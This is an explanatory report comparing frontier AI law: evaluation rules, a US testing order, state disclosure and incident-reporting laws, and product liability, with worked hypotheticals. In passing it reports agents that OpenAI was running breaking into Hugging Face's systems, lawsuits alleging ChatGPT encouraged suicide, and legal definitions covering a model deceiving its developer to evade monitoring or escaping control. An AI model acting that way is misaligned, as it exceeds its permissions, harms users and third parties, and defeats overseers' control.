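Schwab and colleagues searched 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. For each subject, they coded the legal force of a jurisdiction's strongest document and whether it applied across the economy or only within one sector. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law.

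The share is even smaller for evaluation. Of 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Basic Act. In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues count only the EU as having a binding evaluation duty on developers, so they may regard Korea's as weaker. Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without defining what counts as passing.

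Their coding of evaluation rules in eight countries looks like this:

| Country | Reach of the strongest evaluation rule | Legal force | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Across sectors | Not binding | The government tests models that companies submit |
| Japan | Across sectors | Not binding | Government testing, and conditions for selling to the state |
| Singapore | Across sectors | Not binding | The government publishes test methods |
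| India | Across sectors | Not binding | The government publishes guidelines |
| Brazil | One sector | Binding, but only on the courts' own use of AI | A 2023 bill would bind developers |
| Kenya | Across sectors | Not binding | A 2026 bill would bind developers |
| Nigeria | Across sectors | Draft only | A 2025 bill would bind developers |
| Chile | Across sectors | Draft only | A 2024 bill would bind developers |

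Japan relies partly on its power as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, and it requires a check before release and after any major update to the model. A developer that does not sell to the Japanese government can ignore these conditions. But a Japanese expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so calling it "not binding" may understate its effect.

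Singapore publishes unusually practical guides to safety testing, red-teaming and prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads), including its AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit. Developers can choose whether to use them. The only firm commitment is the government's promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models itself. India's 2025 guidelines include a test of whether people can stop or override a system. A separate Indian committee has proposed red-teaming and independent audits for financial services, but these are not yet rules.

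The four draft bills would go further by placing mandatory duties on developers, and the Kenyan and Nigerian bills would also have a regulator accredit AI auditors. But Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024. The two Chilean experts Schwab and colleagues consulted did not expect it to advance in its present form, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

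A developer planning a launch at the end of July 2026 therefore faced no binding evaluation duty as a model developer in any of the eight countries, so the testing rules could not easily explain a later launch in Nairobi than in Singapore. The mapping covers only what documents require, so it cannot show how companies behave. It also excludes defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments, so it would not include a confidential agreement to share a model with an intelligence agency.

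### What a company loses by declining

A US developer that declines a test breaks no law, and the order sets no penalty. But the developer would not learn how its model scores on the classified benchmark, and it would lose the government's help in finding early users. It might also find it harder to win government contracts. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order does not require testing for a contract, but an agency may well prefer a model the government has already tested.

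Government powers outside the order put stronger pressure on developers to cooperate. In June, the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, showing that it could quickly cut a developer off from customers. Competitors that saw this have a reason to cooperate, whatever the order says. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the government's suspension of access to an Anthropic model might affect companies' compliance with the order.

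Yet Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI in force in May, and it did not prevent the restriction in June. The order offers no firmer protection, since it creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. Cooperation may bring goodwill and early warning of the government's concerns, but a developer could submit its model, get a good result and still face restrictions.

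The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it creates significant institutions, including the benchmark and the review period. Skadden thinks it could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. Both readings seem right for companies that depend on the US government as a customer and regulator. Canada has much less influence over the same companies. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it.

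### What a government can do with a bad result

The US order doesn't let the government stop a launch, but a bad test result would still be useful. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. If a new model can break into widely used software, a month's notice gives the government and software makers time to fix some of the flaws before attackers get the model. The government can also advise the developer to add safeguards or start with fewer partners.

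Officials could block the release only with the developer's consent or under another law. Export controls can restrict foreign access, as they did in June, but they are poorly suited to keeping a model from Americans. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

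Schwab and colleagues found government evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its results. Japan can refuse to buy a model, and the British institute can inform ministers and the public. The UK has invested mainly in testers, but a country also needs legal power to stop a dangerous launch.

### Bills before the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, no bill giving the US government power to block a release has become law. The publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

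Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing that the June order disclaims. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but would not set binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for developers to predict a refusal.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It also has a liability clause. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so the present voluntary system would stay in place until mid-2028 even if the bill passed quickly.

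Sponsors must reintroduce any of the three bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bills would also need the signature of a president who has resisted new AI safety rules, or enough votes to override a veto. If the MONITOR Act became law, the United States would have a stricter release rule than the EU.

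## Publishing safety documents and reporting incidents

While Congress debates whether a regulator should approve new models, three states have passed laws on what developers must publish and report. California passed SB 53 first, then New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 uses California's thresholds for training compute and revenue. The EU's Code of Practice covers much of the same ground, but under it developers give more of the detail to the regulator and less to the public.

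No official has to approve these documents, so they are unlikely to delay a launch by much. They matter more after launch, because they determine who finds out when a model has caused harm.

### Frameworks and release reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they recognise dangerous capabilities, decide whether safeguards are good enough for release, and protect unreleased weights. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons.

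The developer sets its own risk thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. New York's wording leaves slightly less room to do so. *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

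Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Many companies already publish a "system card" with a new model, and California accepts one if it contains this information. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

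All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post.

In the EU, the AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report without commercial redactions, but the public may receive much less. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter described earlier, requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher in Berlin could therefore learn more about a model from the report its developer published for California than from what the Code requires the developer to publish.

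### Internal use and registration

The state laws also cover models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to the change. The EU's Code requires no equivalent regular report, since its six-monthly updates concern models already on the market.

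New York and Illinois go further than California by requiring registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but neither state makes registration depend on the model's safety, and the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

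### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, or to a colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

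An accountant who saw a falsified test result would not have these special protections. METR points out that California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee there who reports a breach of SB 53. METR also notes that Illinois amended its general whistleblower law without naming who may receive a report, so employees there may be able to go to the press.

New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU's Code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Enforceable protection comes from the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. According to METR, the directive protects staff with contracts governed by EU law, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California's law.

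### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

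Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which seems too strong. METR reads the act as requiring a check of procedure, and the text supports this. If a developer commits in its framework to a particular test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the developer ran the test and published a summary, but does not have to judge whether the test was any good. Under the EU's Code, outside evaluators test the model itself but do not audit the company's compliance.

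| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, in more detail | Published | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if necessary |
| Report at release | Published | Published | Published, with machine-readable summaries | Sent to the AI Office; summary published if necessary |
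| Internal use | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | No regular report |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Through the EU directive |
| Outside check | Optional | Optional | Annual audit of compliance | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

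The state fines in the table apply only to large frontier developers. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. A state would need to prove many separate violations to reach that figure.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four events:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
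- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

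One injury is therefore enough to require a report if the developer has lost control of the model or someone has stolen its weights. But if a person dies after following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, the developer normally doesn't have to report it under these laws.

That death could be reportable in the EU. The Code covers single deaths, serious harm to physical or mental health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm.

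### Why the EU definition fits systems better than models

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an ..." that directly or indirectly causes any of four groups of harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency, and a model is the component inside it. The definition refers to systems, but the Act also requires developers of models to report "serious incidents". The paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls this a contradiction.

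Suppose a hospital sets up its sorting tool badly and a patient dies. The system has malfunctioned, but the model inside may have worked as intended, and its developer may not know that the hospital uses it. The definition also requires harm to have happened already. The same paper calls this odd in a law otherwise built around risk, which usually means harm that might happen. If a developer discovers that its model can help design a pathogen, that serious danger does not count as an incident under this definition.

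The Code solves much of this problem for signatories. Its test is whether the model's involvement led to the harm, and the deadline runs from the day the developer learns of that involvement. Signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, on social media and in incident databases. They must also tell the companies that build on their models how to report problems.

A company that has not signed has only the Act's definition and its duty to report without undue delay to go by. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance from September 2025 explains incident reporting for high-risk systems but explicitly excludes general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for those models that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

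The gap could matter when someone steals a model's weights. CSIS lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the Act's serious incidents, but that category comes from the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it need not report a theft until the theft causes one of the harms listed in the Act.

### One cyberattack and every deadline

Suppose the developer of Albatross, the largest of the hypothetical models above, earned $600 million in 2026 and has signed the Code. In 2027 the developer counts as a large frontier developer in all three states. Criminals use Albatross to find a flaw in a payroll company's software and copy the records of two million Europeans and Americans. The damage comes to $40 million and nobody is hurt. The developer learns of its model's role at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

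| Deadline | Who must be told | Is a report due? | What triggers the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority, under all three state laws | No | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | No | A critical safety incident |
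| 2 days | EU AI Office | No | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | EU AI Office | Yes, by 6 March | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | EU AI Office | No | A death |
| 15 days, EU | EU AI Office | Possibly, but the five-day report comes first | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties |
| 15 days, California | Office of Emergency Services | No | A critical safety incident |

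The first EU report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. It must also recommend any action the authorities should take. The developer may have to send the report to national authorities as well. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. If it files the first report on 6 March, the next is due by 3 April. It must then file a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

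The three states don't require a report, both because the damage is far below $1 billion and because people directed the attack. Even a $2 billion theft would fall outside the definition if the criminals supervised the model throughout.

Now suppose that Albatross carried out the attack on its own, and that at 9 a.m. on 10 March the developer learns that property damage has passed $1 billion. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 13 March, and to California by 25 March. Illinois's deadline is 72 hours in the enacted text, although CSIS gives it as 15 days. The developer must still report to the EU's AI Office by 6 March, a week before the first state deadline.

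The 24-hour rule applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. If the original $40 million attack began to threaten hospital equipment, the developer would surely want to call the authorities, but these laws would not require it.

A developer may also worry that a report will be used against it in court. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm article from act legal, doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice.

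### China and places with no such duty

In China, a developer's duty to report depends mostly on whether content or use is illegal. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds people using its public AI service to break the law must act against them, keep records and report to the authorities. If the payroll criminals had used a public chatbot in China, its provider would have had to report them even if the damage was small. The article sets no deadline in hours or days.

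Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report a significant incident on their network within four hours, and those running critical infrastructure to report it within one. These rules would apply to the payroll company if it operated in China, but would apply to the model's developer only if the incident affected the developer's own network.

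The UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore appear to have no law that requires a frontier developer to report harm its model helped cause. The United States has no such federal law, and 47 of the 50 states seem to have none either. Data protection or cybersecurity law may still require a hacked company to notify a regulator, but the company may not know that the attackers used an AI model.

Places that don't require incident reports can't count on prompt information from California, New York and Illinois, which do. All three states exempt these reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials in London might therefore first hear of an incident from the company or the press. Release reports, however, are available for anyone in the world to read.

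### What earlier drafts would have required

The best-known provision to be dropped was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers to be able to completely shut down a model, its copies and lightly modified versions of it. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. CSIS reports that the shutdown duty was among the bill's most controversial provisions and went well beyond anything considered for the EU's AI Act.

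Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after strong industry opposition. He argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which favoured standard disclosures over detailed controls, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 followed that approach. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes a shutdown duty. CSIS attributes this to a lack of support among companies and other interested groups.

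In July 2025, California legislators added a mandatory annual outside audit to SB 53, but they removed it before the final vote. The audit would not have started until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. New York also dropped an outside evaluation requirement from the RAISE Act. CSIS points to industry opposition in both cases. Illinois kept its audit, which will start two years earlier than California's would have.

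Legislators also weakened the penalties. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In New York, the maximum fine had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

New York's narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the smaller fines. Willkie notes that the first version of the act covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. These included theft of the weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, according to the National Law Review. If someone had stolen Albatross's weights without hurting anyone, the developer might have had to tell New York within 72 hours. Under the amended act,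 it has to report the theft only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe.

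## Who pays when a released model causes harm

Liability law determines whether a developer must compensate an injured person. Reporting the incident to a regulator does not by itself create that duty. Under fault liability, the victim must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it was careful. In many countries, manufacturers are strictly liable for harm caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

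Fines are separate from compensation because they go to the state. If the AI Office fined the developer of Albatross €15 million after a fatal accident, the victim's family would get none of it.

Like release rules, liability mostly depends on where a company offers its product. An EU court normally applies the law of the country where the victim lives, if the company sold the product there.

### The EU's new product liability rules

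The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Some summaries use 9 December, the date in the original text before the EU corrected it in May.

Models already on the market stay under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new one. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, increases or changes a hazard. A routine chatbot update would probably not qualify, but letting the chatbot make payments from users' bank accounts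 might.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and covers software used through the cloud. If a company builds a medical app on the Albatross model and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from either the app company or the model's provider.

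When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. An authorised representative is anyone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer, so the term seems to include the representatives that foreign developers must appoint under the AI Act.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a business that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. It is less clear whether a developer acts commercially if it gives away a model's weights to win customers for its paid services.

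### Proving a defect in the EU

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be hard for someone with only a chat log, so the directive helps in two ways.

First, a victim who has enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. For a frontier model, the evidence could include test results, complaints from other users and the developer's Model Report to the AI Office. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this is a large change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

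Second, the court presumes that the product was defective if any of these applies:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link, or both, the court must presume whichever of them the victim shows to be likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

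The second presumption could connect liability to the release rules. If a developer skipped the model evaluation required by the AI Act, a victim could argue that the developer had breached a mandatory safety requirement. Courts have not yet decided whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models count as safety requirements of this kind. Breaching the Code of Practice alone would probably not trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary.

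A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence could be important for frontier models, whose failures often surprise their developers, but showing that the developer itself did not know of the defect is not enough. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes the defence and Germany keeps it for most products.

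As long as the developer controls the software, it also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It can't exclude liability in its terms of use. A court may reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

### Harm the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the old €500 deductible for property damage is ending. Only individuals can claim, so a company must rely on other law if a model damages its systems.

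Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability either, so the two million people whose records criminals copied in the payroll attack described earlier would get nothing from Albatross's developer under the directive. They might have a data protection claim, most likely against the payroll company.

The preamble does not treat "information" as a product, which is a harder problem for chatbots. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

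A developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is also just information. The victim could reply that the software produced the words, while the newspaper only printed them. The victim could add that the directive covers harm software causes when it runs. The victim's argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would exclude much of the harm a chatbot can do, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

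### Which member states are ready

An EU directive applies to private companies through national law, so all 27 member states must have the new rules in place by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since passed its law, as the governing coalition confirmed in its press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Bundestag vote had been scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was much further behind. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

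A person injured in Austria after the deadline might therefore have to rely on the old Austrian law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive where its wording allows, and the victim may be able to sue the Austrian state for its delay. Countries that miss the deadline will have lighter liability for a while, but probably not long enough to influence where a company launches a model.

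National laws will also differ in some details. Each country decides how much to award for pain and suffering, and the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier for a victim to benefit from the presumptions for technically complex cases.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, but the directive would have made this easier. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If the victim proved a relevant breach, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

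The proposal applied to any harm for which national law allows compensation, so it could have helped a job applicant whom an AI system rejected because of her sex, or a business that lost money. Neither can use the Product Liability Directive. But victims would still have had to prove carelessness, so the proposal was weaker than strict liability.

The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over whether to revive it. In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. However, the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

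Recent incidents with AI agents have revealed another gap, in liability for harm that a system causes during testing, before the company sells it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports a growing debate over who is responsible for such harm. This summer, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive would not help in such a case if the product had not yet reached the market, and Hugging Face could not claim under it anyway because it is a company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

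### How American tort law reaches chatbots

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. Victims mostly rely on state tort law, which lets people sue for injuries and applies to new products without new legislation. A person hurt by a chatbot can claim that the developer was negligent, that the product's design was defective or that the developer failed to warn of a danger.

Whether a chatbot is a product is disputed here too. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book were not a product. Developers may also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's answers.

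The first important ruling on these arguments came in a case against Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

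Conway also let a claim continue against Google as the alleged maker of a component. This matters for frontier developers because many supply models to other companies' apps. But Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so the case produced no jury verdict or appeal ruling on these questions.

Developers have also won in court. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had shown the journalist warnings about errors and he had not believed the claim. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any harm. The case concerned reputation, so it offers little guidance on physical injury.

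### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o before a Google release. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation about testing is true, it could help prove negligence, even though no law in force at the time required OpenAI to test for this danger.

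Many similar cases have followed. The legal organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits in California and added four more on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The California courts have grouped many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding, so a ruling there could affect many victims.

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. In the October suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing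 of autonomous agents.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same report says that the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September and that seven of the eight state attorneys general are Republicans. Republican officials are therefore using older state laws despite opposition within their party to new federal AI rules.

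Unlike the Raines, a state claiming deception generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. If the state wins, it may keep much of the money as penalties, although courts can sometimes order payments to consumers. The sums can be very large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

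### Laws and bills that would change liability

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 help victims. AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break the law's safety rules and recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

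A draft of the SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. That could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. If the final text created liability without fault, the victim would not have to show that the developer had tested the model carelessly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

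The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their AI systems, if the developers publish enough technical information about those systems. A patient would then have to rely more on a claim against the doctor.

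### China, the UK, Japan and South Korea

China's Civil Code imposes strict liability for defective products, but a court in Hangzhou has refused to apply it to a chatbot. A user had asked about a university and received false information. The chatbot then promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. In a judgment publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the chatbot was a service and that the user had to prove fault. It found no fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. The court also held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow this ruling, and a case about a serious injury might end differently.

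The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods. It probably does not cover software that people download or use online, so someone harmed by a chatbot would normally have to prove negligence. Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable property, which includes a robot with faulty software but not a web app on its own.

South Korea's Product Liability Act has a similar limit. Where the Act applies, a court can award up to three times the loss if a manufacturer knew of a defect, took no proper action and caused serious physical harm. A Korean company that puts Albatross into a household robot could therefore face a much larger claim than one that offers the same model as a chatbot.

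### One injury under three laws

Suppose that in 2027 a translator asks the Albatross chatbot how much of a prescription drug she can safely take. She takes the dose it recommends, which is ten times the correct one, and suffers permanent kidney damage. Her treatment costs $60,000 and she loses $40,000 in earnings. The developer had found serious dosing errors in one of every 200 answers during testing, but released the chatbot anyway, with a notice that answers may be wrong.

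| | Germany | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | A defect, the injury and the link between them | That the design caused the injury, or that the developer's carelessness did | That the developer's carelessness caused the injury, if the court follows the Hangzhou ruling |
| What evidence she can get | Her chat log, and test records whose disclosure is necessary and proportionate | Her chat log, internal messages, test records and sworn testimony from staff | Her chat log, and specific documents that the court orders the developer to produce |
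| What she can recover | Treatment costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering | The same, and punitive damages in serious cases | Treatment costs, lost earnings, disability compensation and a limited sum for distress |

In Germany and California, an injured person must first persuade the court that her case is about a defective product and not just wrong information. If she fails, she can still try to prove negligence. If she succeeds in California, one of the state's two tests for design defects is very favourable to her because, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

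The test records help her in all three places, but they are most valuable in California. If they provide clear and convincing evidence that the developer consciously disregarded users' safety, a jury there can award punitive damages. German courts do not award them under product liability law. A Chinese court could award them only if it treated the chatbot as a product and found that the developer knew about the defect.

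If the German court awards $50,000 for pain and suffering, the total is $150,000. Her health insurer would recover the treatment costs it had paid. In China, disability compensation is roughly average local income × 20 years × the degree of disability. With an average income of 54,000 yuan and a 30% disability, this is 324,000 yuan, or about $46,000. With the same medical bills and lost earnings added, the total is close to Germany's, but she has to prove fault to get it.

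A California jury might award $900,000 for pain and suffering, bringing the total to $1 million. German victims would then have to win almost seven times as often for the developer's expected costs to be equal, or about 27 times as often if the jury added $3 million in punitive damages. These awards are invented, but a gap in this direction is realistic.

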